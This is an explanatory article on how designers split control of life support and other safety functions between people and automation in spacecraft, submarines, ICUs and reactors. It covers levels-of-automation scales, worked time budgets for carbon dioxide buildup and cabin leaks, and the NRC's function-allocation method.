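# Dividing control between people and automation in sealed habitats

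## Sealed habitats and the terms used for sharing control

A sealed habitat is a place, such as a submarine or spacecraft, whose occupants cannot leave quickly and depend on machines for breathable air, pressure or temperature. The life-support equipment runs mostly automatically because it must work continuously and the crew has other things to do. People still supervise the equipment, repair it and sometimes override it. Designers must therefore decide in advance which actions the machines may take alone and which require a person.

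Suppose the scrubber that removes exhaled carbon dioxide from a space station's air shuts down while the crew sleeps, and the gas starts to build up in the cabin. The scrubber's software could try to restart it, switch on a standby unit, or sound an alarm and wait. Controllers on Earth are awake and can send commands by radio. The crew can reach the hardware, but something has to wake them first. Which of the three may act without first getting permission?

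The International Space Station faced a version of this problem in July 2009, when its American-built air scrubber shut down with a record 13 people on board. *NASA Revives Air-Scrubbing System on Space Station*, a Space.com report, traced the shutdown to a heater that stuck on and tripped a circuit breaker. Flight controllers restarted the scrubber in a manual mode, which needed extra staff on the ground to do work that software normally did. Dunn (2009), writing for the Associated Press, described this repair as temporary. NASA hoped that a software patch would restore automatic running.

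### Four settings

Evidence on how to share control comes from submarines, spacecraft, intensive care units and industrial control rooms. In each, automatic equipment keeps a physical quantity within limits while a person with several other duties monitors the equipment. The settings differ in who is in danger and who can reach the controls.

A submarine crew lives inside the system it operates. Contact with shore is limited when the boat is submerged, so people on board make most decisions about the air. Unlike a spacecraft, the boat can often come up for fresh air. Astronauts also live inside their system, but they share its operation with a large staff on the ground. Sim, Cummings and Smith (2008), in *Past, present and future implications of human supervisory control in space missions*, counted more than 150 people working directly in Mission Control during a Space Shuttle flight, and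 described both the Shuttle and the station as dependent on its real-time support. A crew bound for Mars could not rely on real-time support from the ground, because radio signals would take too long.

A crew in orbit can leave its habitat, but only for another sealed vehicle. In 2026, five astronauts sheltered in a docked SpaceX capsule while Russian cosmonauts dealt with suspected air leaks elsewhere on the station, the Colorado broadcaster KRDO reported. The capsule, about four meters wide, would have taken them home if the situation had worsened.

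A patient on a ventilator depends on a machine just as closely, but is often sedated and cannot operate it. Doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists make the choices, but it is the patient who suffocates if a choice is wrong. Help is close by, though. If the ventilator fails, a nurse can disconnect it and squeeze a breathing bag by hand. The problem of control is similar to that in a sealed habitat, even though a hospital bed is not a habitat in the ordinary sense.

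Much of the research on how people supervise automatic systems comes from plant operators, who usually sit in a control room some distance from the hazard. Their experience applies only partly to sealed habitats, because an operator who is unsure what is happening in a chemical plant can often shut the process down and investigate. Shutting down the air supply of a submarine or a patient leaves limited time to restore it before someone is harmed.

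### Authority, responsibility and ability

Control authority is the power to make a command take effect, whether a person or a machine holds it. Responsibility means being answerable for an outcome. Ability means having what the task requires, including skill, information, working equipment and enough time.

A person can have authority over a system and responsibility for it without being able to control it. On 25 July 2023, a power outage in Houston disrupted NASA's normal communications with the space station for about 90 minutes, although nothing on board had failed. ScienceAlert's *NASA Lost Contact With ISS For First Time in Unexpected Power Outage* reports that NASA spoke to its astronauts through Russian communication systems in the meantime. A controller in Houston whose duties covered the scrubbers would still have had the authority to command them and would have had to answer for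 bad air in the cabin, but could not have sent an ordinary command while the normal link was down. If a scrubber had tripped then, the crew or the onboard software would have had to respond first, and it would have mattered a good deal whether the rules allowed them to do so.

Lack of time has the same effect as a broken link. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) point out that a person may understand a situation perfectly and still have too little time to respond. They question whether it is wise to blame that person merely because the design gave them full authority. Using examples from driving, where the margin may be a second or two, they also question the common principle that the human must always have the final say. The air in a sealed cabin usually gives people more time than a driver has before a collision, but the point applies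 to any failure that develops faster than people can respond. People should not be held responsible for something they have no power to change, or given authority over equipment they have no practical means of controlling.

Authority may also move during a mission. Alemany, Morse and Easter (2007) studied this in *Control Authority Network Analysis Applied to Lunar Outpost Deployment* for Constellation, NASA's since-cancelled program to return people to the Moon. They use "control authority" slightly more broadly, to cover who or what makes each decision in each phase of a mission and when that decision passes to another person or computer. Each function in their scheme has a primary holder and at least one back-up, chosen from the crew, the ground staff and the computers in both places. Back-ups are included because any holder may be unavailable. For example, ground staff can have too many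 problems at once, and crew members get tired or fall ill.

### Two layers of control

Automatic life support generally has two layers. In the regulatory layer, fast, simple controllers hold valves, flows and pressures at set values, much as a thermostat holds the temperature of a room. The slower supervisory layer, which may be a person or a machine, chooses the set values and responds to faults.

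Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a laboratory simulation that includes both layers. The program, AutoCAMS, simulates the life support of a remote space capsule. Its regulatory layer consists of five subsystems that, in normal operation, keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges without help. The participant supervises them. When a fault occurs, a warning light comes on and a timer starts. The participant must then work out which of nine malfunctions has occurred, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor, and send the matching repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant has to control the affected subsystem by hand. After a wrong order, the manual work continues until a correct repair is complete.

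In the simulation, as in the job it represents, the supervisor has little to do to the air system itself most of the time. When a fault occurs, the supervisor must diagnose it and, at almost the same time, regulate the system manually. Sim and colleagues define human supervisory control by this intermittent contact, in which the person gives commands and receives feedback now and then, and divides attention among many tasks in between.

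"Manual control" does not necessarily remove the lower layer, either. Shuttle pilots landed by hand, but Sim and colleagues explain that a computer filtered the pilots' commands, partly to prevent dangerous oscillations between pilot and vehicle. Similarly, someone who takes over a life-support system may be choosing a new pressure for automatic valves to hold, or may be opening and closing the valves directly, which is far more demanding.

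### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

Early arguments over automation tended to treat it as all or nothing. According to Sim and colleagues, Apollo engineers first expected to build a spacecraft so automatic that the astronauts' only real decision would be whether to abort in an emergency. The astronauts pressed for more control. A 1963 cartoon made fun of both extremes, since a crew that flew everything by hand would struggle with the workload.

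*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) deals with a different machine, the undersea teleoperator, which is a remotely operated vehicle with mechanical arms and sensors. The report is the source of a ten-level scale that later writers applied to aircraft, spacecraft and much else. The table paraphrases Sim and colleagues' version of the scale.

| Level | What the computer does |
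|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
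| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

For a sleeping crew, the step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the scale, because it changes what happens when nobody replies to the software. If the software proposes to start a standby scrubber at level 5, the scrubber stays off until someone approves. At level 6, the scrubber starts if nobody replies before the time runs out.

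The station's own scrubber is harder to place on the scale. According to NASA, it uses a series of beds filled with materials that trap water vapor and carbon dioxide. The beds keep carbon dioxide within specified limits while losing as little air and water as possible to space. Reysa, Russell and Knox (2001), in *International Space Station (ISS) United States Carbon Dioxide Removal Assembly Blower Anomaly*, add that the station's air-revitalization equipment runs and detects failures automatically, under software that can be overridden. Routine operation is therefore at about level 7, since the software acts and the ground receives the data. Level 8 may better describe individual valve movements that nobody looks at unless there is a problem.

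Recovery from a fault can be much less automated than routine running. In June 2018 the scrubber in the station's American laboratory shut down after a fault in one of its valves. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2018) records that the first attempts at recovery failed. A second scrubber was already running in another module, and a further device, the Amine Swingbed, went into service to help control carbon dioxide over the weekend. Teams planned to replace the valve on the Monday. People made the plan, so this part of the work is near the bottom of the scale, perhaps at level 1. The same machine therefore scores about 7 for routine running and about 1 for recovery, and an average score of 4 would misrepresent both.

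### The four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

A single number also hides which part of a task the machine performs. A system may be very good at gathering data and have no power to act on it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The station's scrubber then looks roughly like this:

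| Stage | Routine running | Recovery from a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors, automatically | Sensors, plus whatever checks people request |
| Analyzing it | Software compares readings with limits | Software flags the fault; engineers look for the cause |
| Deciding | Software follows its programmed cycle | Ground teams, in consultation with the crew |
| Acting | Software operates valves and heaters | Ground sends commands; crew replaces parts |

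This is more informative than a 7 and a 1. During recovery the machine still does most of the sensing and some of the analysis, and people do the rest. The three automated aids that Manzey and colleagues added to their simulated capsule also differed in how many of these stages they handled. The first diagnosed the fault, and the second also listed the necessary actions. The third, which corresponds to level 5 of the older scale, also carried out those actions once the participant had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. Researchers use the phrase "degree of automation" for how much of the sensing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine does in total for a given function.

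Alemany and colleagues instead split the process into seven steps. They include a separate step for confirming a decision because human spaceflight often requires a second decision-maker for critical functions. Their scheme also allows a different party to take each step. For example, a computer on the spacecraft might sense a problem, a computer on Earth might analyze it, and ground staff might then choose the response.

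That flexibility addresses a weakness in the ten-level scale, which includes only one person. On the station, authority and physical access often belong to different groups. In one case NASA reported, astronauts replaced the scrubber's blower and a valve, and the ground team then tried and failed to restart the machine. The groups may also need to discuss what to do next, and neither scale represents such discussions. During Expedition 46, when no system was removing carbon dioxide, its partial pressure (the part of the air pressure due to that gas) rose above 3.0 millimeters of mercury, roughly ten times the value outdoors on Earth. Spaceflight101's *Maintenance Work on Tap for Space Station Crew after String of Systems* describes a discussion between the commander, Scott Kelly, and Mission Control about whether the crew should stand down from some of its planned work. The level remained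 well below the dangerous range, and work continued.

### Why the scales do not choose a design

Both schemes describe an arrangement after someone has chosen it. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the ten levels were a reply to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Critics objected that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, and the book replies that the 1978 report was never meant to give any. The older Fitts list, which sets out what people and machines each do better, was an attempt to assign the work.

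Parasuraman and colleagues offered the more ambitious four-stage model as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. Its stages and levels set out the options but do not rank them. Designers have to judge each option, above all by its effect on the people who run the system, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in complex plants, agreed with a critic that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ frustratingly from what observers see.

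Each side in the dispute over landing spacecraft automatically could state its position as a number on a scale from one to ten, but the numbers would not help to decide between them. NASA never tested the Shuttle's automatic landing system in flight because it judged the risk too high with so few vehicles. Pilots also believed that using the system would weaken their awareness and control, while others argued that it might cut the high cost of training. Sim and colleagues found the same disagreement over the next lunar lander, and in 2008 they judged the arguments on both sides largely qualitative and still unresolved.

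For the scrubber that fails at night, a designer might well favor level 6, which gives the crew a limited time to veto the start of a standby unit. The scale does not set that time, which depends on how fast carbon dioxide rises in that cabin and how long a sleeping person needs to wake up, read the display and understand it.

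## Measuring how much time a failure leaves

How long a sleeping crew should have to veto the start of a standby scrubber depends on a time budget. The time available runs from the start of a failure to irreversible harm. The response fits within it only if

time to detect + diagnose + decide + act + see the effect < time available

Test pilots plan steep dives in a similar way. According to *TSM Theory and Practice*, a flight-test manual, engineers developed a measure called time safety margin after the pilot David Cooley died trying to recover an F-22A from a high-speed dive.

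The time people need to take control varies. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, 2025) asked 47 ship's captains how long they took to reach the bridge and understand the situation when a junior officer called them. In emergencies the average was 2.9 minutes, but some captains needed 10. Their most stressful calls had left them about 8 minutes on average, more than enough for a typical captain but too little for the slowest. The captains rated the bridge's automatic alarms ineffective in 11 of 37 such calls, and the officer's explanation ineffective in only one. These are recollections from a small sample, but they give a rough idea of how long a crew member might need after an alarm at night.

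### Four people in 100 cubic meters

Suppose four people live in 100 cubic meters of air at 295 kelvin (22 °C), and each breathes out about 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. If scrubbing stops completely, the ideal gas law gives the rate at which the partial pressure rises:

rate = N × G × R × T ÷ (M × V)

Here N is the number of people, G is each person's output, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), T is the temperature, M is the molar mass of carbon dioxide (0.044 kilograms per mole) and V is the volume of air. Four kilograms a day is about 3.8 moles an hour, which adds 93 pascals, or 0.7 millimeters of mercury (mmHg), every hour. The time to reach any limit is the remaining rise divided by this rate.

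The assumed output is close to the figures in NASA's technical brief *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)*, which gives 1.04 kilograms per person per day with exercise and 0.91 without. Output also varies through the day. When all four crew members are asleep, the rise slows to about 0.46 mmHg an hour. Half an hour of hard exercise by one person adds about 0.6 mmHg, nearly as much as the whole crew adds in an average hour.

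The current *NASA Spaceflight Human-System Standard* (NASA, 2026) limits carbon dioxide to a one-hour average of 3 mmHg. An earlier requirement allowed 3.8 to 7.5 mmHg, and NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023) attributes the change to evidence from flights and research. The standard sets no emergency limit because missions differ in length, access to medical care and what the crew must be able to do. NASA's *Spacecraft Maximum Allowable Concentrations for Airborne Contaminants* no longer lists carbon dioxide either. The 15 mmHg used here is therefore only a reference point. It is close to the 14.9 mmHg reached on Apollo 13, the highest level recorded in an American spacecraft according to a 2010 NASA report on carbon dioxide exposure in flight.

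| Carbon dioxide rises from 2 mmHg to | Average day | Crew asleep |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mmHg, the current limit for a one-hour average | 1.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 4.5 mmHg, above which astronauts have reported fatigue and nausea | 3.6 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 15 mmHg, about the Apollo 13 peak | 19 hours | More than a night |

The 3 mmHg limit is meant mainly to reduce headaches, and crossing it does not injure anyone. The habitat therefore exceeds the limit after 1.4 hours, but serious harm would take much longer.

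This calculation assumes that the air is well mixed, that nothing leaks and that the scrubber has failed completely. *The Impacts of Cabin Atmosphere Quality Standards and Control Loads* describes the fuller version, a cabin material balance, which engineers use to size equipment. It compares what the crew produces with what the scrubber removes. If removal is proportional to the partial pressure, a scrubber that held the cabin at 2 mmHg and then lost half its capacity would let the level reach 3 mmHg in about four hours and settle at 4 mmHg. Poor mixing can leave less time than this calculation suggests, because without enough airflow, exhaled gas can collect around a person while a sensor across the cabin still shows a normal reading.

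Volume matters as much as the number of people. The descent capsule of a Russian Soyuz spacecraft holds roughly 4 cubic meters of air. With no scrubbing or ventilation, two people in that space would raise the carbon dioxide pressure by about 9 mmHg an hour, taking it from 2 to 15 mmHg in an hour and a half.

Oxygen falls much more slowly in relation to its limit. At NASA's rate of 0.82 kilograms per person per day, the four people use up about 0.8 mmHg an hour, from a starting level of about 160. The standard's floor applies to inspired oxygen, which allows for the water vapor that air picks up in the airways:

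inspired oxygen = (total pressure − 47 mmHg) × oxygen fraction

Ordinary air at sea level provides an oxygen pressure of about 150 mmHg. NASA's minimum is 127 mmHg, averaged over one hour, and the crew's breathing alone would take about 30 hours to lower oxygen to that level. NASA accepts that level indefinitely if someone monitors the crew's health, so serious harm from lack of oxygen is days away. Carbon dioxide would pass 15 mmHg long before then.

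### A hole in the wall

A leak to space is a much faster failure. Air rushes out of the hole at the local speed of sound, and the flow falls in proportion to the pressure left in the cabin. If the air temperature stays constant and no tank adds gas, the time for the pressure to fall from p₀ to p is

t = V ÷ (0.685 × C × A × √(R′T)) × ln(p₀ ÷ p)

where A is the area of the hole, R′ is the gas constant for air (287 joules per kilogram per kelvin) and C is 1 for an ideal opening. A hole of 1 square centimeter loses about 20 liters of cabin air every second. The pressure falls from 101 to 70 kilopascals (kPa) in about 31 minutes. A ragged hole that passed only 70 percent of the ideal flow would take about 44 minutes, and a hole of 1 square millimeter would take about two days.

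The pressure of 70 kPa is well inside NASA's allowed range of 34.5 to 103 kPa, but the lower limit is for oxygen-enriched air. In ordinary air, inspired oxygen falls to the 127 mmHg floor near 87 kPa, after about 13 minutes. At 70 kPa, breathing the air is like breathing mountain air at 3,000 meters, which healthy people can tolerate. After a little more than an hour, it is like breathing at about 6,000 meters, where many people who are not used to the altitude would soon have trouble thinking clearly.

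The crew would have little time to spare. An alarm set to sound after a fall of 1 kPa would go off within a minute. If a sleeping crew member then needed 3 to 10 minutes to get up and understand the situation, as the captains did, two to nine minutes would remain to find the leaking compartment and close a hatch before inspired oxygen fell to its minimum. If the crew slept through a ten-minute veto period, carbon dioxide would rise by less than 0.1 mmHg if the scrubber had failed, but pressure would fall by about 11 kPa if the hull had a hole.

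### Failures that leave seconds or minutes

A submarine's stern planes are the horizontal fins near its tail that pitch the boat up or down. If they jam in the dive position at speed, the boat drives itself toward the depth at which its hull would collapse. Soucacos and Beale (2006) warned that such jams can be catastrophic in either direction, since the boat may also break the surface out of control. The time available is roughly

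time = depth to spare ÷ (speed × sine of the dive angle)

*An Operator Experience with a Hierarchical Real-Time Control System (RCS)* (Huang, 1996) describes a submarine crossing open ocean at 15 knots and a depth of 200 meters. With its nose 20 degrees down, such a boat would use up 100 meters of spare depth in 38 seconds. At 5 knots it would take nearly two minutes, and at 25 knots about 23 seconds. These times leave out how long the boat takes to tip forward, which gives the crew more time. They also leave out the depth the boat loses while the crew pulls it out of the dive, which leaves them less time and may be the larger correction.

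Navies deal with this in advance by limiting the combinations of depth and speed that a boat may use. A fast boat must stay well above its maximum depth so that it has time to recover from a jam or flooding. It must also stay deep enough not to hit a ship if the planes jam and drive it toward the surface. These limits became more important as submarines got faster. Until the end of the Second World War, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarine Maneuver Control* (1992), very few submarines could exceed 10 knots submerged. Naval officers then considered it adequate for separate operators to work the bow and stern planes by hand at normal speeds of two to six knots.

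Soucacos and Beale designed an automatic controller that responds to a jam by changing the boat's speed as well as moving its working control surfaces. *Modelling and Control of Blowing-Venting Operations in Manned Submarines* (2011) gives another reason to automate an emergency ascent in its discussion of a simulated rise from 100 meters. The operators may still be busy with the fire or flood that made the ascent necessary. A time budget that assigns the same people to both tasks at once is too optimistic.

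A patient who cannot breathe unaided has one to several minutes of oxygen if the ventilator's tube comes off. NASA gives a sleeping astronaut's oxygen use as 0.36 grams a minute, or about 0.28 liters, and a resting patient's use is similar. The lungs hold perhaps 2.5 liters of gas after a breath out. If the ventilator was delivering ordinary air, only about 0.35 liters of this is oxygen, little more than a minute's supply. If it was delivering pure oxygen, the supply might last seven or eight minutes. Diseased lungs hold less gas and fever raises oxygen use, so a very sick patient may have much less time.

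Reactor designers instead start by choosing a grace period, during which the plant must stay safe with no action by its operators, and then provide enough automatic protection to cover it. Periods of 20 or 30 minutes are common, and some recent designs that rely on natural circulation for cooling aim for 72 hours. A 30-minute grace period would be easy to meet for the habitat's scrubber, because carbon dioxide would rise by only about 0.35 mmHg in that time. Meeting it for the hole would require an automatic system to isolate the leak or feed in gas. Without one, the cabin would fall to 70 kPa before anyone had to respond.

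A failing rocket leaves no time for a grace period. An alert person can react to a simple, expected signal in about a quarter of a second, but needs much longer to interpret an unexpected one and choose a response. *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) requires the system to monitor the rocket during ascent and start an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophic failure. The stated reason is the "time to effect", meaning how soon the failure would harm the crew. The crew and the ground can also start an abort, since they may have data that the automatic system lacks, and the crew has some power to inhibit one. If safety officers order the destruction of a rocket that has gone off course, the abort must start automatically and the destruction must wait until the capsule can get clear.

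NASA concedes that no monitor will catch every failure in time. The requirement rests on a judgment that an automatic abort gives the crew the best chance available, and on the experience of two Soyuz crews who survived catastrophic failures on the pad or during ascent because their abort systems worked.

### Distance from Earth

Ground controllers can take part in a decision only if the signals have time to travel. A radio message from Earth takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits. A question from Mars and its answer can therefore take about 45 minutes, even if the controllers reply at once.

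If the 1-square-centimeter hole opened in a habitat near Mars when the planet was farthest from Earth, cabin pressure would fall to about 78 kPa by the time the first alarm reached Earth, and to about 59 kPa by the time an immediate reply came back. The ground's only contribution to the first response would be the procedures and training it had provided beforehand. After a scrubber failure, ten exchanges with Earth would take seven and a half hours, which fits within the 19 hours it takes to reach 15 mmHg but not the 1.4 hours it takes to reach the normal limit.

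The failure on Apollo 13 was slow enough for ground staff to help. After an oxygen tank exploded in 1970, the three astronauts used the lunar module as a lifeboat. It did not have enough canisters of lithium hydroxide, which absorbs carbon dioxide, and the command module's spare canisters were the wrong shape. According to NASA, ground staff worked out how to adapt the spares with plastic bags, duct tape and a suit hose, and the carbon dioxide level dropped from 14.9 to 1 mmHg. The crew was close enough to Earth for ground staff to talk them through the repair.

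NASA requires that any function whose loss would be catastrophic be able to run without communication from Earth. This applies even in low orbit, where the signal delay is negligible but the link can fail.

### How slow failures mislead

Having 19 hours to respond can encourage people to wait, but some of that time passes before they know anything is wrong. If the alarm uses the one-hour average, as the limit does, it sounds half an hour after the actual level passes 3 mmHg, which is nearly two hours after the failure. An alarm that responded to a steady rise of 0.2 mmHg could sound after about 17 minutes. NASA requires environmental data in a form that allows this kind of trend analysis, and suggests sampling oxygen and carbon dioxide every five seconds. However, station levels fluctuate widely over hours and days, as NASA noted in 2010, so such a sensitive alarm would sometimes wake the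 crew when nothing was wrong.

More data does not necessarily speed up diagnosis. Huang observed that a submarine operator in an emergency may not have time to read through raw data, and recommended concise displays in terms the operator already uses. Responding to the failure can also involve waiting. In the submarine Huang describes, an operator switching to the emergency motor has to watch the main turbine slow to a stop before disengaging its shaft.

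The longest wait may come after the repair. The Thermal Amine Scrubber, a device under test on the space station, removes 3.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day, roughly what four people produce, when the carbon dioxide level is 2 mmHg. If the crew restarted a scrubber of about that capacity at 15 mmHg, the level would take more than seven hours to fall back to 3 mmHg. After a restart at 4 mmHg, the reading would fall by less than 0.2 mmHg in the first 15 minutes, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuation. The crew might need an hour to be sure the repair had worked, and if it had not, the level would have risen another 0.7 mmHg by then. Someone who expects a quick result may also undo a correct repair, thinking it has failed.

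Meanwhile, the rising carbon dioxide affects the people doing the work. Astronauts have reported headaches at 2.8 to 4.5 mmHg, and *Carbon Dioxide Threat in Space* (Evans, 2025) cites a finding that each additional 1 mmHg doubles the risk of a headache. It is less clear whether these levels impair thinking. NASA describes the older research as conflicting, and cites several recent studies on Earth in which astronaut-like volunteers and submarine officers performed no worse at the levels usual in spacecraft and submarines. Those results do not cover a cabin where the level is rising toward 15 mmHg. The Apollo 13 crew did careful manual work at a high level, but with a great deal of help from the ground. A prudent plan would have the crew finish the difficult diagnosis in the first three or four hours, before carbon dioxide reaches the range associated with fatigue and nausea. A crew that slept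 through the alarm for eight hours would wake at about 5.7 mmHg, already in that range.

In October 1976 the two cosmonauts of Soyuz 23 landed in a freezing lake during a blizzard. Their parachute filled with water and dragged the capsule under, and they had to close the ventilation to keep the lake out. A helicopter eventually pulled the capsule to shore. Rescuers found both men alive, but carbon dioxide had left them unable to carry out even a simple emergency procedure.

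## Deciding which functions go to people and which to machines

Function allocation is the design step in which designers assign each necessary function to people, machines or both. Machines have to handle failures that happen too fast for people to respond. Most failures in a sealed habitat leave enough time for either to respond, so designers need other grounds for choosing.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects companies that want to build a reactor to document how they divide functions between people and machines. Its guide for reviewing their work is the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), last revised in 2012. The guide builds on research that the NRC sponsored in the early 1980s, including *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983), which sets out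 a step-by-step method.

Their company had earlier searched the literature and the histories of military procurements for a case in which someone had allocated functions in an orderly way for a whole system. It found none, although defense regulations required designers to allocate functions.

### The procedure

Designers begin by listing what has to happen, without naming the equipment or who will operate it. The NRC's examples for a reactor include controlling the nuclear reaction and keeping enough coolant around the fuel. For a habitat, "keep carbon dioxide at a safe level" is a better entry than "run the scrubber", because designers can then also consider chemical canisters, a larger cabin or an open hatch to another module.

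For each function, designers also record how to tell whether it is needed, available, operating, succeeding and safe to stop. For example, power to a standby scrubber shows that carbon dioxide removal is available, and airflow through the scrubber shows that it is operating. Only the carbon dioxide reading shows that it is succeeding, because air can flow through exhausted absorbent without losing any carbon dioxide.

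Pulliam and colleagues then put a series of questions to each function. In condensed form:

1. Is automation mandatory? It is if people could not survive where the work takes place, if the task is too fast or complex for them, or if a law or safety policy demands it.
2. If so, is automation feasible? It may cost too much, arrive too late or be too unreliable. If a function must be automatic and cannot be, the designers have to divide it differently or change the design.
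3. Must a person do it? Some laws and labor agreements require this. People also keep the basic decisions about what the plant is for and when it runs. The designers then check that a person can actually do the task.
4. Who should do the rest? The team breaks each function into parts, such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and estimates how well people and machines would perform each one. Many functions end up split. If either would do well, cost or preference can decide.
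5. Do the tasks left to people make a coherent job? The team looks at workload, training, the information people will have and whether anyone would want to do the work.

The second question matters for a habitat's worst leaks. A hole of 10 square centimeters, ten times the size of the one considered earlier, would bring the oxygen in the crew's airways down to NASA's minimum in about 80 seconds. A sleeping crew could not respond in that time. If no automatic door could close in time either, the designers would have to change the habitat, perhaps by having people sleep behind closed hatches so that a leak elsewhere would not drain their air.

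Pulliam and colleagues expected a small team of engineers and human-factors specialists to assign each function in a few minutes on the first pass, accepting reasonable guesses. The chair makes the decision, even against the majority, and records the reasons and any important dissent. A second, stricter pass tests the guesses, and the cycle repeats as the design becomes more detailed. The NRC wants the analysis kept up to date until the plant closes.

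The check on whole jobs can uncover problems that don't appear when each function is considered separately. Suppose the crew must close a hatch against a leak and also restart the scrubber if it fails. Each duty is reasonable on its own. But if four people retreat into half the habitat's volume and nothing there removes carbon dioxide, the gas builds up twice as fast as it would in the full volume. It would reach the normal limit in about 40 minutes, while the crew was still dealing with the leak.

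### The Fitts list

The fourth question depends on what people and machines each do well. The psychologist Paul Fitts proposed the best-known comparison in 1951. This table paraphrases the version in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us...* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a literature review by NRC staff.

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
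| Perceiving patterns of light and sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Much of the left-hand column is out of date. Instruments can detect fainter signals than the eye or ear, and computers can store and search far more than anyone can remember. AI systems recognize patterns, generalize from examples and revise a plan when it fails. Judgment is harder to score, partly because people disagree about what good judgment is. Dickerson and colleagues doubt that a fixed list is still useful for allocating tasks, but they think designers can benefit from comparing what people and machines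 contribute.

New entries would not fix the list's other weaknesses. Pulliam and colleagues objected that many such comparisons assume that machines will be good at whatever people do badly. People and machines are both good at sorting objects slowly by size, and both are poor at weighing many competing values. The researchers therefore scored each function separately for people and for machines, and plotted the scores on a grid. A function that scores badly for both needs a redesign, and the researchers put flying an aircraft in the early days of aviation in this group. They did not number the axes, because each score combines too many considerations to measure on one scale.

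Using a list of abilities also assumes a fixed set of tasks, but automation changes the tasks. With an automatic scrubber, the crew no longer has to work valves by hand, but it has to calibrate sensors and investigate false alarms. The list doesn't show whether one person can simultaneously do everything assigned to people, either.

### Jobs made of leftovers

Pulliam and colleagues observed that designers tend to automate as much as they can afford to, without asking whether they should. Under this leftover allocation, people get whatever functions remain. Even the researchers' own grid assigns a function to people "by default" if a machine would perform it unacceptably and people can do it acceptably.

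The job left to people depends on what the technology can't do, so its parts may have little to do with one another. Designers usually automate the routine work first, which leaves people with long periods of watching, a few chores and an occasional emergency that was too difficult to automate. People also lose practice at the manual work they may have to take over.

Operators also lose track of what a system is doing when a machine controls it. Someone who adjusts a valve has to know its position and expect a result. Pulliam and colleagues argued that people who only monitor learn more slowly and respond less effectively in emergencies. In their example, a reactor has a small coolant leak, and an automatic controller keeps the level steady by drawing on reserves. The operators notice nothing until an alarm sounds. They first try to add more coolant from the reserves, not knowing that the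 controller has already used them up.

In a sealed habitat, a regulator that feeds in gas to hold the cabin pressure steady can hide a slow leak until the tanks are nearly empty. The crew needs to see how much gas the regulator is using as well as the cabin pressure.

Pulliam and colleagues suggested giving people some work that a machine could do equally well. These tasks should help people follow the state of the plant, and should be neither trivial nor so difficult that they lead to mistakes. The NRC also accepts keeping people aware of the system, and preventing boredom, as reasons to assign them a function. But every manual task is another chance for error, so this approach makes most sense for tasks where a mistake does little harm and is easy to notice.

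Some tasks must be left to people, because nobody can automate the response to a failure that nobody foresaw. Sim and colleagues counted seven failures on NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers that would have ended the mission or severely limited it without human help. About a week after it began driving on Mars, the rover Spirit stopped communicating for three days while its software restarted hundreds of times a day. Operators got it running without its faulty flash memory and later repaired the software. When one of Spirit's wheels began to fail, engineers experimented with a test rover on imitation Martian soil and found that Spirit could drive backwards.

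These repairs worked because the operators could send low-level commands and had a copy of the machine to practice on. They also had time, since no one's life depended on the machine during its three days of silence on Mars. A habitat's crew would be in serious trouble after three days without a scrubber. Designers should therefore plan for unforeseen repairs as a function in its own right, with access, tools and enough backup air to allow time for the work.

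### The NRC staff review

Dickerson and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers had developed better allocation methods since 1983. They searched three databases with 64 terms and found 8,729 separate sources. They narrowed these to 2,088 by title, 638 by abstract, and 164 after a first reading of the full texts. The final set of 123 papers included some they found through other papers' reference lists.

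The search may have missed some recent methods. To keep the work manageable, the team discarded the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 hits, and it named function allocation and levels of automation as examples of topics that broad. The team used reference lists to recover missed papers and found 44 this way, more than a third of the final set, but reference lists favor older and better-known work. The team also excluded research on driving because it considered the tasks too different from running a nuclear plant.

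About 39 percent of the papers used only descriptive methods, such as categories and expert discussion. Another 24 percent used quantitative methods, which typically measured or simulated human performance, and 27 percent combined the two. The quantitative methods first appeared about five years after the descriptive ones, but the team found no meaningful trend toward them over time, even though computing became cheaper over four decades.

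Scales of automation were much more popular and were discussed in 112 of the 123 papers. Most of the descriptive methods were based on the ten-level scale or the four-stage model. The papers overwhelmingly recommended moderate automation, around levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. Nearly all of those that discussed keeping people involved recommended that a person make the high-stakes decisions.

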